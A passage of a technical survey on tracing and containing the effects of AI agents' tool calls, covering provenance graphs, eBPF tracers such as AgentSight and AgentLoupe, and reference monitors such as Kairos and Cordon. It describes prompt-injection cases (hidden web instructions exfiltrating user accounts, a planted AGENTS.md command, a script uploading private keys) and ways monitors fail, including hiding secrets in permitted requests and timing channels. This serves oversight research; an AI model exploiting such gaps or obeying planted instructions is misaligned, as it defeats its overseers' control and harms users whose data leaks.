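Lee and colleagues dealt with this by treating a process as a series of smaller ones. They examined 94 long-running Linux programs and found that all are built around loops that handle one request or input per pass. Their tool, BEEP, identifies these loops from training runs of a program, then modifies the program to log the start of each pass. Each pass becomes a unit with its own inputs and outputs. For the server above, this reduces the number of pairs from 1,275 to 50.

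Units sometimes pass work to one another. In the Apache web server, for example, one thread puts a request in a queue and another thread picks it up. BEEP also logs selected reads and writes of memory to connect the two halves of the job.

Lee and colleagues compared BEEP with the standard Linux log and two refinements that take less work. One records which part of a file each process used, and the other cuts a process's history at each read from the network. The table gives the number of edges in each graph.

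| Case | Standard log | Parts of files | Cuts at network reads | BEEP's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward from a malicious program | 354 | 354 | 145 | 23 |
| Forward from the break-in | 2,135 | 2,135 | 2,135 | 4 |
| Leak of a secret file | 51 | 51 | 51 | 6 |

Recording parts of files made no difference, because the programs involved read whole files. Cutting at network reads shortened the first graph but removed the phishing email that had started the attack. In the third case, an employee opened three secret files in an editor and copied from one into a web page. Judging by the standard log, any of the three could have leaked through any of 38 connections, while BEEP's graph contained only the file and connection actually involved. For 100 randomly chosen files from a day of ordinary use, the average graph fell from 786 edges to 67.

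BEEP can miss a real link if its training runs never exercised the code that passes the work along. Lee and colleagues think this is unlikely, since a program's main workflow rarely changes with its input. *MPI* (2017) expresses less confidence that training can be made correct and complete, and has programmers mark the units in the source code instead.

The reduction from 2,135 edges to 4 depends on such a judgment. BEEP drops the links through `.bash_history` because the unit that reads the file passes no work to the units that run later commands. In training, BEEP found no memory accesses in bash that it needed to log. But if the user had pressed the up arrow and rerun a command the attacker had planted, that command would have depended on the edited file, and BEEP's graph would probably have lacked the link.

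### Tracking data and pruning by rarity

Taint tracking marks data as it enters a process and follows the marks through individual instructions, so an output is treated as depending only on the inputs whose marks it carries. Doing this all the time is slow. Inam and colleagues describe systems that instead record enough to replay the machine's execution later, so an investigator can do the detailed tracking only where it is needed.

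Taint tracking that follows only copied data misses some dependencies. For example, a program might read a setting and then write one of two fixed messages. The setting determines which message appears, but none of its data is copied into the message.

Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019) object in *NODOZE* that companies often can't modify proprietary programs or run realistic training sessions for them. They prune the finished graph instead. Their system counts how often each kind of event has occurred in the organization, scores rare events highly, spreads the scores to neighboring events and keeps the most unusual part of the graph. In one example, a browser had connected to many sites, and the pruned graph kept only the two rare addresses. They tested the system on 364 security alerts, 50 of which came from staged attacks and malware. For those 50, its graphs were about a hundredth the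 size of those from earlier tools.

Pruning by rarity works if the events that matter are unusual. In the running example they probably aren't, because computers routinely run scheduled jobs that delete old logs. Pruning could easily remove E5, even though the link from the script to the deletion is real.

Some systems discard log entries before anyone builds a graph. Inam and colleagues tested eight methods of discarding entries, using logs from a US defense research program. The method that removed the most shrank the logs by 87.3%. All eight together shrank them by only 90.7%, because they mostly remove the same entries. Methods that removed more tended to leave logs that were worse for detecting anomalies.

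### Dependence that leaves no edge

The opposite error is a real dependence with no edge in the graph. Two processes can share a region of memory and exchange data through it with ordinary instructions. The kernel log records the system calls that set up the sharing but not the exchanges. A cautious tool links the two processes in both directions for as long as they share the memory, which avoids missing real links but adds some false ones.

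In *Lprov*, Wang, Kwon and colleagues (2018) found a related gap in system-call tracing, which does not reveal how shared libraries, the code that many programs load into their own memory, contributed to an event. Gaps also arise when information passes through people. If the developer sees "tests passed" on the screen and tells a colleague to release the software, nothing on the first machine connects the script to the release.

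Effects are even harder to trace when the action causes another program to do nothing. Suppose the script leaves behind a lock file, and the nightly backup program finds it and exits without copying anything. The search reaches the backup program because that program read the lock file, but it can't return a backup that was never made. Like the earlier backup that failed on a full disk, this one shows up only in a comparison with what would have happened if the agent hadn't acted.

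A failed operation can also carry a dependency. After E5, another program might look for an old log, fail to find it and write an empty summary. The summary depends on the deletion only through the failed attempt to open the file. Houssel and colleagues argue that a provenance graph should contain only operations that succeeded. That makes sense for a write that the kernel refused, since it changed nothing. But a failed read still gives the process information, so leaving it out can break a chain of dependence. Inam and colleagues say that tools recording at the kernel's security checks can't reliably capture failed attempts.

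Logs also lack edges that they should contain. Kimm, Mishra and Sekar (2026), in *Minding the Gap*, examined the most complete data set they knew from the same defense program. It had about 159,000 files and 11,600 processes that nobody could identify, and about 2.6 million pipes (channels between processes) with no recorded reads or writes. Some of the processes were unidentified because logging often starts after a program does. Some entries were also out of order. If a child process's first actions appear in the log before the entry for its creation, a single forward pass skips them.

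The data also contained false links that did not come from dependency explosion. When one user's program writes to a terminal and another user's program later reads from a terminal with the same name, the graph links the two programs, even though the first wrote to a screen and the second read from a keyboard. Kimm and colleagues counted about 4 billion possible paths through such devices. Giving a device's input and output separate names removes these paths without losing any real links. To recover missing identities, they built a tool that queries the kernel about unfamiliar processes and files while they still exist. In one test, an existing logger left 75 of 190 processes unidentified, and the new tool identified them all.

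Heavy loads cause larger losses. Houssel and colleagues ran bursts of 50,000 network, file or process operations and counted how many each system recorded. The four systems that build graphs lost 90 to 100% of the operations in most tests. The fifth, eAudit, lost none, but it outputs a stream of events and doesn't build a graph. A typical tool call performs far fewer operations than these stress tests did. Still, none of the systems checks that the kinds of events it records are enough for a complete graph.

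### False links or missed ones

Any method that captures every dependency will sometimes include false ones. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007), which concerns database queries, requires provenance to link each part of an output to every part of the input it depends on. It proves that no algorithm can always determine whether such a set of links is minimal, and develops approximations that may include false links but don't omit real ones.

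The best argument for accepting false links rather than missing ones when tracing an agent's action is that an overseer can then rule out anything outside the footprint. If false links are the only errors, the footprint is an upper bound on effects, meaning it contains every effect that occurred and perhaps some other events. For example, if the search never reaches the payroll database, the agent's call did not alter it. If links are missing, the overseer can't draw that conclusion, and repairs based on the footprint may be incomplete.

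Kimm and colleagues disagree, calling false links "equally harmful." An analyst who has to follow thousands of meaningless paths may give up or decide that no attack took place. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) notes that graphs can exceed a million edges, and cites a survey in which technical managers wanted about 10 to 100. False links also make repair more damaging. *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay* (2006) describes Taser, a recovery system that reverts changes to files after an intrusion. Reverting all 512 files that the standard log linked to the staged break-in would have destroyed much of the user's own work.

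The argument for accepting false links holds only if the log is complete, which the measurements above make doubtful, and if the footprint leaves something out. Once the search has passed through cron, the upper bound may include most of the machine, and an overseer can't use it to show that anything was unaffected. Splitting processes into units is therefore more valuable than pruning by rarity, which removes true links whenever they are common. When splitting works, it removes only false links, so the result is still an upper bound but a much smaller one.

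Pruning is still useful for deciding what a person reads first, as long as the full log is kept. Saving storage is not a strong reason to delete entries. In tests by Inam and colleagues, ordinary compression shrank the logs by a factor of 22.8 without losing any data, while filtering shrank them by a factor of 10.8 at best.

For an agent, someone also has to work out which process a tool call started before the search can begin, because a kernel trace has no entry for the call itself. Tools such as AgentSight and AgentLoupe address this problem.

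## Tracing system events back to an agent's request

To trace a system event back to an agent's request, a monitor has to match system calls made by numbered processes to text that arrives over an encrypted connection, such as the model's call to run `run_tests.sh`.

Matching system events to an agent's requests is useful because a tool log leaves out much of what an action does. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent's system calls while it checked a bibliography for invented references. In one step, the agent ran code it had just written, which its log records as a single action. The system calls show that the code connected to a reference database 35 times to look up seven titles. *AgentSpy* also describes a tampered script that uploads the user's private keys and then runs the check the task requires. The agent's log of that step contains one command,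 which exited successfully.

AgentSpy runs the agent in a separate virtual machine, starts recording once setup is complete, and attributes everything the agent's processes do to the run as a whole. This avoids joining events to individual calls. It works well for comparing runs, but it doesn't give the footprint of one call among fifty.

### Reading messages before encryption

Tools that try to link system events to an agent's request mostly use eBPF. A developer attaches a small program to a chosen point in the kernel, such as the start of a system call, and the kernel runs the program whenever execution reaches that point. Before the kernel loads the program, a component called the verifier analyzes its code. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the verifier rejects any program if it cannot confirm, for example, that the control flow is bounded and every memory access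 is valid. An eBPF program can store data between events in tables called maps, and it sends its records to software outside the kernel through a buffer.

eBPF programs can also attach to functions outside the kernel, including those in the library where a program encrypts its traffic. This is how a monitor gets at the model's messages. In OpenSSL, a common library of this kind, the function `SSL_write` takes data to encrypt and `SSL_read` returns data it has decrypted. A probe on the first copies each prompt before encryption, and a probe on the second copies each response after decryption. The response contains the tool call. The monitor therefore obtains the declared call without relying on the harness's transcript, which the agent's own tools may be able to edit.

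The method needs no change to the agent's code, but someone has to find the right library function for each harness, and the monitor has to reassemble responses, which often arrive in fragments. The verifier allows an eBPF program only 512 bytes of stack memory, so Bao and colleagues recognize prompts and responses in the kernel by keywords near the start of a message and leave the rest of the decoding to ordinary software. They cap each captured record at about 128 KiB and flag any they cut short.

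### AgentSight: matching events to responses

AgentSight, the tool by Zheng and colleagues, starts from a model's response and looks for events that fit it. One set of probes copies the messages, and another reports new processes and selected system calls, including those that open files, run programs and connect to the network. A kernel filter tracks the agent's process tree and discards events from outside it.

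A matching engine then uses three signs that an event belongs to a response: its process descends from the agent, it follows the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and its arguments contain something from the response, such as a filename, web address or command. A second language model, acting as a security analyst, then reads the joined trace and explains what looks suspicious.

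Suppose the model outputs a request to run `run_tests.sh`, and 20 milliseconds later the harness starts a shell with that name among its arguments. The timing, the arguments and the process tree all link the shell to the request. The script writes its report (E1) much later, and the model's output never mentioned the report, so only the process tree links that write to the request. The filter drops cron's processes, so the deletion of the old logs (E5) never reaches the matching engine.

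Zheng and colleagues write that the three signs together establish causation "definitively," but they call the same linking "heuristic" when they describe the software. They do not say what the engine does when the signs disagree.

Three case studies tested AgentSight. In the first, a coding agent had to build a project whose README led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, from which a second model identified the attack. In the second case, AgentSight caught an agent repeating a failing web search. In the third, it followed six agents working on one code repository and showed that they were delaying one another by locking files. These cases show that a trace that joins requests to system events is useful to read, but not how often the links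 are right. In the first case, the attack also ran inside the agent's own process tree, where matching is easiest.

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) examines how matching goes wrong, for example when two subagents in one harness run the same script at the same moment and both processes fit the command's process tree, time and arguments. Its tool links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits within a window of at most three seconds, and it marks every link as inferred and non-causal. On constructed event streams with several candidates, the tool made no link, while a rule that chose the nearest candidate made false links. But when Wong and Chen removed the true process and left a similar one, the tool linked the command to the similar one.

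Their tool can miss a process when it collects events by taking snapshots at intervals. It detected a child process that lasted about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs when the snapshots were 20 milliseconds apart, and in none of 30 when they were 500 milliseconds apart. AgentSight's probes fire on each event, so they don't miss processes between snapshots, but any tracer that loses events under load can make the same error.

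### AgentLoupe: labels that travel with files

Bao and colleagues built AgentLoupe to trace effects that leave the agent's process tree. When its probes detect a new prompt, the kernel assigns a numbered label, the `chain_id`, to the thread that sent the prompt. The label then passes from one thing to another at fixed hand-offs. The table lists the rules for these hand-offs and shows how they apply to the running example, where the developer's request has the label 7.

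| Kernel event | What happens to the label | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| A process starts another | The child inherits it | The script, the installer and the background process (E3) carry 7 |
| A process writes a file | The file's inode, the kernel's record of the file, receives it | The report (E1) and the job file (E4) carry 7 |
| A process connects or sends a message | The connection receives it | The installer's connection (E2) carries 7 |
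| A process receives a message | The process takes the connection's label | Another local program that the script contacted would carry 7 |
| A process opens a file | The process takes the file's label | Cron carries 7 once it loads the job file |
| A process runs a file as a program | The process takes the file's label | The clean-up job carries 7 if the test script wrote its program |

Cron then starts the clean-up job, which inherits the label, so E5 can be traced to the developer's request from an hour earlier without matching events by time. Bao and colleagues' list of system calls doesn't include the one that deletes a file, so the record might show only that the job ran `rm`, not that it deleted anything.

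With these rules alone, labels would spread much as dependencies do in any provenance graph. An agent that opened one labeled file would carry the label into all its later work. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new chain at each independent prompt. For example, if an agent loads a file with label 7 at startup and its user then types a request, the agent gets a new label, say 12, and AgentLoupe writes one record connecting 12 to 7. Everything the agent does next carries label 12.

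Under two further rules for labels that arrive later, an older label can't replace a newer one, and a label from one session can't enter another. AgentLoupe still records each refused transfer and links the chains. In the running example, the second agent's edit (E6) therefore carries that agent's own label, and a link leads from its chain to the first agent's. Readers of the trace can decide whether to count the edit as an effect of the first agent's call.

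As in the forward search, cron can still pass the label to unrelated jobs, such as the nightly backup. Users can set labels to expire, but an expiry of 30 minutes would also lose E5.

A single label can also cover several tool calls. In one of the case studies below, one chain covers five exchanges with the model. If a request leads an agent to run the tests, edit a file and run the tests again, the events from all three steps can share one label. To find the call responsible for the scheduled job, a reviewer then has to follow the process and file records inside the chain.

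*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) passes labels between processes, files and network operations in a similar way, but mainly to block actions that break a policy. Three of the researchers also worked on AgentSight.

### Two delayed attacks and the cost of labels

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe with Claude Code on the two staged attacks mentioned earlier, the hourly cron job and the instruction left in a file. In the cron case, the agent's process had exited by the time its script opened a shell for the attacker. The script's inode had kept the label, so the scheduler's processes received the label when they opened and ran the file. The connection carried the label too. AgentLoupe wrote 165 log entries, all in one chain. A language model given the chain reported both the cron entry and the shell, with a stated confidence of 0.95.

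In the other case, the file was `AGENTS.md`, which holds project instructions that coding agents load. The planted instruction connected ordinary requests to a shell command that only printed "hacked." The 126 log entries formed two chains, one for each session, and the label on the file linked them.

In both cases the trace led back to the right exchange. AgentSight's design does not allow this, because no process tree connects the two halves. This comparison is based only on the tools' designs, and Bao and colleagues leave testing both tools on such cases in the same environment to future work.

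They did compare the tools' effect on speed, averaging five runs of each of three tasks. The first column below comes from the original tests of AgentSight, which averaged three runs on another machine with an older version of the agent.

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, later test | AgentLoupe without passing labels | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
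| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Differences of a percentage point or two mean little here, because the number of exchanges with the model varies from run to run. A negative overhead is presumably noise. Compiling a program involves few exchanges, and nearly all of AgentLoupe's 7.7% overhead on that task comes from passing labels. An overhead of 8% is tolerable for most coding work, so it is not the main reason to doubt the approach.

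### Agent-Warden: marks without messages

Agent-Warden, the tool by Cui and colleagues, marks the agent's process at the start and passes the mark along by four rules, without reading the model's messages. A child process inherits its parent's mark, a marked process marks any regular file it writes, a process that reads a marked file becomes marked, and a parent becomes marked when its marked child ends.

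The formal version is short. Let τ be a row of bits, one for each process and file, where 1 means marked. After each event that can pass on a mark,

τ′ = τ ∨ (τ ⊗ C)

where C is a matrix with a single 1, in the row of the event's source and the column of its target. The symbol ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of multiplication and addition, and ∨ keeps the marks already made. Take the test script, the report and the second agent, in that order, and suppose that Agent-Warden monitors only the first agent. At the start τ = (1, 0, 0). When the script writes the report, τ becomes (1, 1, 0), and when the second agent reads the report, it becomes (1, 1, 1). If the second agent had read the report first, its bit would have stayed 0. This is a forward search in time order, performed as the events happen.

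A single bit can mark a process as possibly influenced by the monitored agent, but it can't identify the request involved. To trace a marked process back to `run_tests.sh`, an overseer would still need something like AgentSight or AgentLoupe.

Cui and colleagues tested one prepared scenario in which an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated monitoring script later read it. They ran it 30 times for each combination of two processor types and two ways of storing the marks, and all 120 runs produced the expected graph. This shows that the software applies its rules reliably, but not that the rules find the right effects, because the expected graph came from the same rules. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's own software reports, did not record the later read. Agent-Warden slowed a synthetic workload of file and process operations by 0.2 to 3.5%.

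Cui and colleagues state that Agent-Warden follows only processes and regular files, so in the running example it would record the installer's process but not its connection to the package server (E2). They also state that it keeps its marks on files only in memory. If the machine restarts before the job runs, the mark on the job file is lost, along with the link to E5.

The fourth rule can also mark too much. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that if a child outlives its parent, the rule may mark the new parent Linux assigned it, often the system's first process. Taken literally, the first rule would mark everything that process starts afterward, which could be most of the processes on the machine. The background process in E3 could trigger this by ending.

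### Beside tool-level tracing

Most research on tracing agents covers activity above the kernel level. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording and relating the steps of an agent's run. Nearly all of them deal with steps, tool calls, their arguments or the claims in an answer, and the survey's comparisons of systems include no kernel-level tracer.

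Tool-level tracing can provide information that kernel events can't. For example, one surveyed system, Agent-Sentry, checks whether an argument of a sensitive call came from an untrusted source. A kernel trace shows only that data entered the harness and that a call came out. Tool-level records mostly cover what led up to the call, while kernel records mostly cover what followed from it.

The survey also distinguishes use from dependence. A step uses everything the harness supplied to it but depends only on the things whose absence would have changed what it did, so it may use ten documents and depend on one. A log can record use, but dependence generally has to be inferred, for instance by replaying the step without the document. The same distinction applies to AgentLoupe's labels, although Bao and colleagues call the association the labels provide "definitive." The kernel recorded that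 cron opened the labeled file, but that doesn't establish whether the file affected a later event.

Wang and colleagues conclude that builders of auditable agents should keep logging at the step level and spend the remaining budget on replay. This advice undervalues detailed records for agents that run shell commands. A step-level log of the bibliography task doesn't contain the 35 connections, and nobody can test whether a later event depended on a file that no record mentions.

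### Measuring false and missed links

Nobody has measured how often AgentLoupe's labels create false links or miss real ones. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments on chains whose true links are known. AgentSight and Agent-Warden have no published rates either. Kernel tracing has blind spots, so the labels probably miss some links. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that an event was unrelated to the agent.

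Two of the survey's proposals suggest how to run the experiment. To find the links a tracer misses, researchers need a complete list of what happened, which ordinary observation can't supply because the missing links went unrecorded. Wang and colleagues suggest running agents in a specially built harness that records everything. For system events, researchers could more simply plant the links themselves, by writing scripts that leave behind known files, background processes and scheduled jobs. They could then run the scripts on a machine that is also doing unrelated work and count how many of the planted links the tracer reports.

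To detect false links, researchers would need to replay the later process. For each link the tracer reports, they would restore the file to what it would have been without the agent's call, run the process again and see whether it behaves differently. If it behaves the same over several repetitions, the link is probably false. Suppose they plant 40 links and the tracer reports 120, including 36 of the planted ones. The tracer has missed 10% of the planted links. If the other 84 reported links make no difference on replay, 70% of the links it reported are probably false.

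The second half takes a lot of work, because each link needs at least one replay and each replay needs a faithful copy of the machine. Even then, some links will be debatable. Wang and colleagues point out that annotators may disagree about whether something present but unnecessary counts as a dependency, and want any score published with the annotators' rate of agreement. The planted links avoid most of this difficulty and would take less work, so that half could be run first.

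## The footprint as the effects that cross a checked boundary

Tracing starts from events that have already happened, and nobody knows how many links the current tools miss. An overseer can avoid much of this work by setting up the machine in advance so that every file change and network request has to pass a checkpoint before it takes effect. The checkpoint's log then lists them all, and the checkpoint can also stop the ones that nobody authorized.

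On this view, an action's footprint is the set of effects that cross a checked boundary. It leaves out effects that stay inside the boundary, such as a temporary file in the agent's sandbox, and later effects outside it, such as what a server does with a request. The definition is useful only if the effects that matter can get out only through the checked boundary, so most of the work goes into building systems where that is true.

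### The reference monitor

The idea comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it. The study's panel concluded that no commercial system could withstand a malicious user with that much freedom. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do.

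A reference monitor must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the monitor can switch it off. The system must always invoke it, which security researchers call complete mediation. It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Anderson showed how a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system failed all three. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own region of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. Treating the operating system as the monitor didn't help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze. Testers had also broken into it several times. Failed attempts would have proved little, since another team might have found a flaw the testers missed.

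Complete mediation still fails in ordinary agent software. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested five agent frameworks that can pause a run until a person approves an action. In all five, another action running in parallel could take effect during the pause.

### A contract over effects

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) applies the reference monitor to agents that look for security flaws in websites. Such an agent has to attack the client's servers and no others, so training it to refuse all attacks would make it useless. Instead, the operator writes a contract, and a monitor checks each effect against it.

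The contract covers a finite list of effect classes. For web testing, these are NET (network requests), FS (file access) and EXEC (starting a program). Each event records its class, details, time and the agent responsible. The details of a network request include its destination and HTTP method, which is the type of request. GET retrieves a page, HEAD retrieves only information about the page, and POST submits data.

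The monitor allows an event only if it passes five tests:

- Scope: the contract covers the event's target, which is an address, a file path or a program.
- Allowed: the contract permits this kind of effect with these details.
- Not forbidden: no prohibition applies. A prohibition overrides a permission.
- Budget: for each limited resource, the event's cost plus the cost of all earlier allowed events stays within the limit.
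- Disclosure: any data that the event declares it will send goes to a permitted recipient.

In the paper's example, a client lets an agent test every subdomain of `example.com`. The agent may send up to 10,000 GET and HEAD requests. It may not touch files or start programs, and it may send its findings only to the operator's dashboard. The agent then attempts six requests.

| Request | Decision | Reason |
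|---|---|---|
| GET to `api.example.com` | Allowed | Passes all five tests |
| HEAD to `login.example.com` | Allowed | Passes all five tests |
| GET to the admin page of `api.example.com` | Allowed | Passes all five tests, though the reply is a redirect to `admin.example-corp.com` |
| GET to `admin.example-corp.com` | Denied | Out of scope |
| POST to `api.example.com` | Denied | The contract doesn't allow POST |
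| GET to `evil.com`, carrying data | Denied | Out of scope, and not a permitted recipient |

The redirect shows why the monitor checks effects rather than tool calls. Web clients often follow redirects automatically, so a single call to fetch the admin page could produce both the third request and the fourth. The third request's address is in scope and the fourth's isn't, even though the same client may well own both. The monitor treats the redirected request as a new event and denies it.

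The agent attempts the last request because a page on the client's site contains hidden instructions to send the findings to an outsider. The monitor denies the request without having to work out why the agent made it.

### The soundness theorem

The guarantee depends on what David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption. Every real effect in the listed classes must correspond to an event, and the monitor must handle each event before the effect occurs. The records must also be correct, and denied effects must not occur.

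Let C be the contract and P any finite sequence of events that the agent proposes. Let Run_C(P) be the sequence that remains once the monitor has removed the events it denies. The theorem is that Run_C(P) satisfies C for every P. The proof goes one proposal at a time:

1. Before the first proposal nothing has happened, so the contract holds.
2. Suppose the contract holds after some number of proposals, and the agent proposes another event.
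3. If the monitor denies the event, the sequence of allowed events stays the same, so the contract still holds.
4. If the monitor allows the event, the event has passed all five tests against that sequence, so the contract holds for the longer sequence too.

The proof makes no assumption about the model, so the result holds whether the model is well-meaning, confused by hidden instructions or deliberately trying to break the contract. The researchers also checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

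The theorem is nearly true by construction, since the monitor removes whatever would violate the contract. Making the assumption hold on a real machine is the hard part, and Lean can't check that. If even one tool can reach the network without passing through the monitor, the theorem doesn't apply. *Alignment Contracts* develops the theory and doesn't test an implementation.

Some harms remain possible even when the assumption holds. The event records leave out the content of requests, so an agent can hide a secret inside a permitted request. It can also signal through the timing of its requests. The records in the example also leave out the path of a web page, so this version of the contract couldn't forbid the admin page while allowing the rest of the site. And if the operator writes a contract that permits a harmful action, the monitor will allow it.

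A sensible contract for `run_tests.sh` might allow it to start programs, write to the project folder and contact the package server. The report (E1) and the download (E2) would pass. The monitor would deny the new scheduled job (E4) because cron's files lie outside the project folder. That would prevent the deletion of the old logs (E5), so nobody would have to predict it or trace it afterward.

### Choosing where to check

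The web-testing contract depends on the HTTP method, so the monitor must sit where the method is visible. A kernel hook can detect a connection to the server behind `api.example.com`, but it receives only ciphertext, so it can't distinguish GET from POST. David and colleagues therefore require a checkpoint that handles the unencrypted request, such as a tool wrapper or a web proxy. Kernel hooks can still check file access and new processes.

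A tool wrapper can read the method of a request that the agent makes with a web tool, but when the agent uses the shell, the wrapper sees only a command such as `run_tests.sh`. *Tether* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents that use a terminal, points out that earlier monitors assume structured calls with known meanings and explicit targets. Shell commands have neither. Running a command to see what it does is unsafe because it may delete files or leak data before the monitor can intervene.

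*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the checkpoint at the edge of a virtual machine that contains the whole agent. File changes and network requests pass through a monitor on the host computer, and they look the same whether they come from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote. Programs inside the virtual machine encrypt their web traffic to a proxy, which decrypts it for checking before contacting the real server. The checks add about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per request, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

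The table compares what the three kinds of checkpoint would receive when the test script runs the package installer.

| Checkpoint | What it receives for E2 |
|---|---|
| Tool wrapper | The command `run_tests.sh` |
| Kernel hook | The installer's process and the server's address |
| Edge of the virtual machine, with a decrypting proxy | The server's address, the HTTP method and the package requested, but not the process responsible |

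Hempel and colleagues give three guarantees, which hold even if the agent is fully hostile. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. The guarantees depend on the virtual machine having no unmonitored way out. The connection to the model's provider is an exception, so they have to assume that the provider doesn't help the attacker.

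Moving the checkpoint changes the footprint. With this checkpoint, the background process (E3) does not count as an effect because it stays inside the virtual machine, but anything it sends out does. If cron also runs inside the virtual machine and the old logs are in a folder that the monitor protects, their deletion (E5) passes the checkpoint like any other file change, an hour after the call. The monitor would log the deletion but not which call led to it. This checkpoint therefore gives a footprint for the whole agent, and finding the call responsible still requires tracing.

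### Requested and realized effects

Many monitors approve an action before it starts instead of checking its effects one by one. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give a condition under which this is safe. Req(a) is the set of effects that action a requests, as the monitor understands the request. Eff(S, a) is the set of effects that a actually produces in state S, which includes the agent's tools, memory and settings. The condition is that the action does nothing beyond the request:

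Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a)

The user also fixes a ceiling B, the largest set of effects the agent may ever have permission for. The agent's current permissions, P, can grow or shrink during the task but must stay inside B. The monitor admits an action only if everything it requests is in P. Together these give

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

The first step holds by the condition, the second by the monitor's check, and the third because the system removes anything outside B from the permissions. So if every protected effect comes from an action that the monitor admitted, and the agent can't alter the monitor, every protected effect lies within B. An agent may earn wider permissions by doing well on its task, but only the user can raise the ceiling.

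Zhang and Zhang show how the argument fails when the monitor's information is out of date. Suppose a coding agent has permission to edit a repository and run tests locally. Its harness then loads a new network service without notifying the monitor. The agent starts the test runner with settings that send the output to the new service. The request describes only a local test, so the monitor admits it, and the output leaves the machine. The monitor has applied its rule correctly, and the agent can do this any number of times. This can also happen if a tool stays the same but the remote service behind it changes.

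`run_tests.sh` can break the condition even if nothing changes. If the monitor interprets the request as "run the tests and write a report," E2 and E4 are both outside it. The monitor could restore the condition by treating any script as a request for everything the sandbox permits, but the user would then have to authorize all of that before running any script. Checking individual effects avoids this problem because the monitor approves the file change or the connection itself.

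The ceiling applies to effects one at a time. An agent with permission to read a secret and send messages can therefore leak the secret while staying under the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang report no measurements, so it isn't known how often the condition fails in real systems.

### Why no procedure can check every program in advance

No procedure can work out beforehand what every program will do, so a monitor cannot always rely on prediction to approve scripts safely. David and colleagues derive this limit from the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will ever finish.

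Suppose a procedure D could examine any program and always answer correctly whether it would ever attempt a forbidden effect, such as deleting a protected file. We could then use D to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program M and any input x.
2. Write a new program T that simulates M running on x. The simulation happens entirely in memory, so it attempts nothing forbidden. If the simulation finishes, T tries to delete the protected file.
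3. T attempts the deletion if M finishes on x, and never attempts it otherwise.
4. Ask D about T. The answer tells us whether M finishes on x.

But no procedure can solve the halting problem. If one could, we could write a program that applied the procedure to its own code, then ran forever if the prediction was "finishes" and finished if the prediction was "runs forever." The prediction would be wrong either way, so D can't exist.

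The proof rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but people can still analyze particular ones. It may be easy to confirm that a ten-line script never deletes anything. An automatic tool can also reject any program it can't confirm is harmless, though this means it will also reject some harmless ones.

A monitor that checks effects as they occur doesn't face this problem, because it only has to evaluate the current effect. However, it may have to do so before it has enough information to tell whether the effect is harmful.

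### Holding effects until the task is checked

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a service outage. The agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is routine, but the message may reveal the key.

Their system, Cordon, delays the decision until the whole task can be judged. It treats the task as a transaction, a term from databases for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. It works in three stages:

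1. While the agent works, Cordon applies file changes to a shadow copy that the agent can see but other programs can't. It puts messages and other outgoing actions in a queue. It also records which earlier results went into each change or message.
2. Before anything takes effect, Cordon checks the changes, the queue, the recorded dependencies and the agent's permissions together.
3. If the check succeeds, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the queue. Otherwise it discards both.

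In the outage example, the check would follow the recorded path from the logs through the summary to the message. Cordon can also catch commands whose text looks harmless. In one test, a routine helper command added data to a settings file for SSH, a program for logging in to other machines. The change appeared in the shadow copy, and Cordon blocked it. An earlier system, *Atomix* (2026), similarly holds irreversible effects until a final commit, if all tool calls pass through its adapters.

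Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. They designed the workflows themselves by combining nine kinds of existing defense with five kinds of risk, such as leaked secrets and mass deletions. With no protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Cordon caught all 45 before they took effect. Existing defenses, which the researchers had adapted for the tests, caught 14 in time, detected 5 too late and missed 26.

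This comparison favors Cordon because the workflows contain the kind of harm it was built to catch, and its own rules helped define what counted as a violation. The 14 is also a total over nine kinds of defense, each facing five workflows, so it isn't the score of any one defense or of several working together. The tests are good evidence that Cordon works as designed, but weak evidence about how it would handle attacks that someone else devised.

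Cordon did little harm to ordinary work. On a subset of one existing benchmark, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a subset of another, it scored 100% either way. On the risky workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when every approval request was granted. When risky steps were rejected, tasks ended sooner, after an average of 23.6 seconds.

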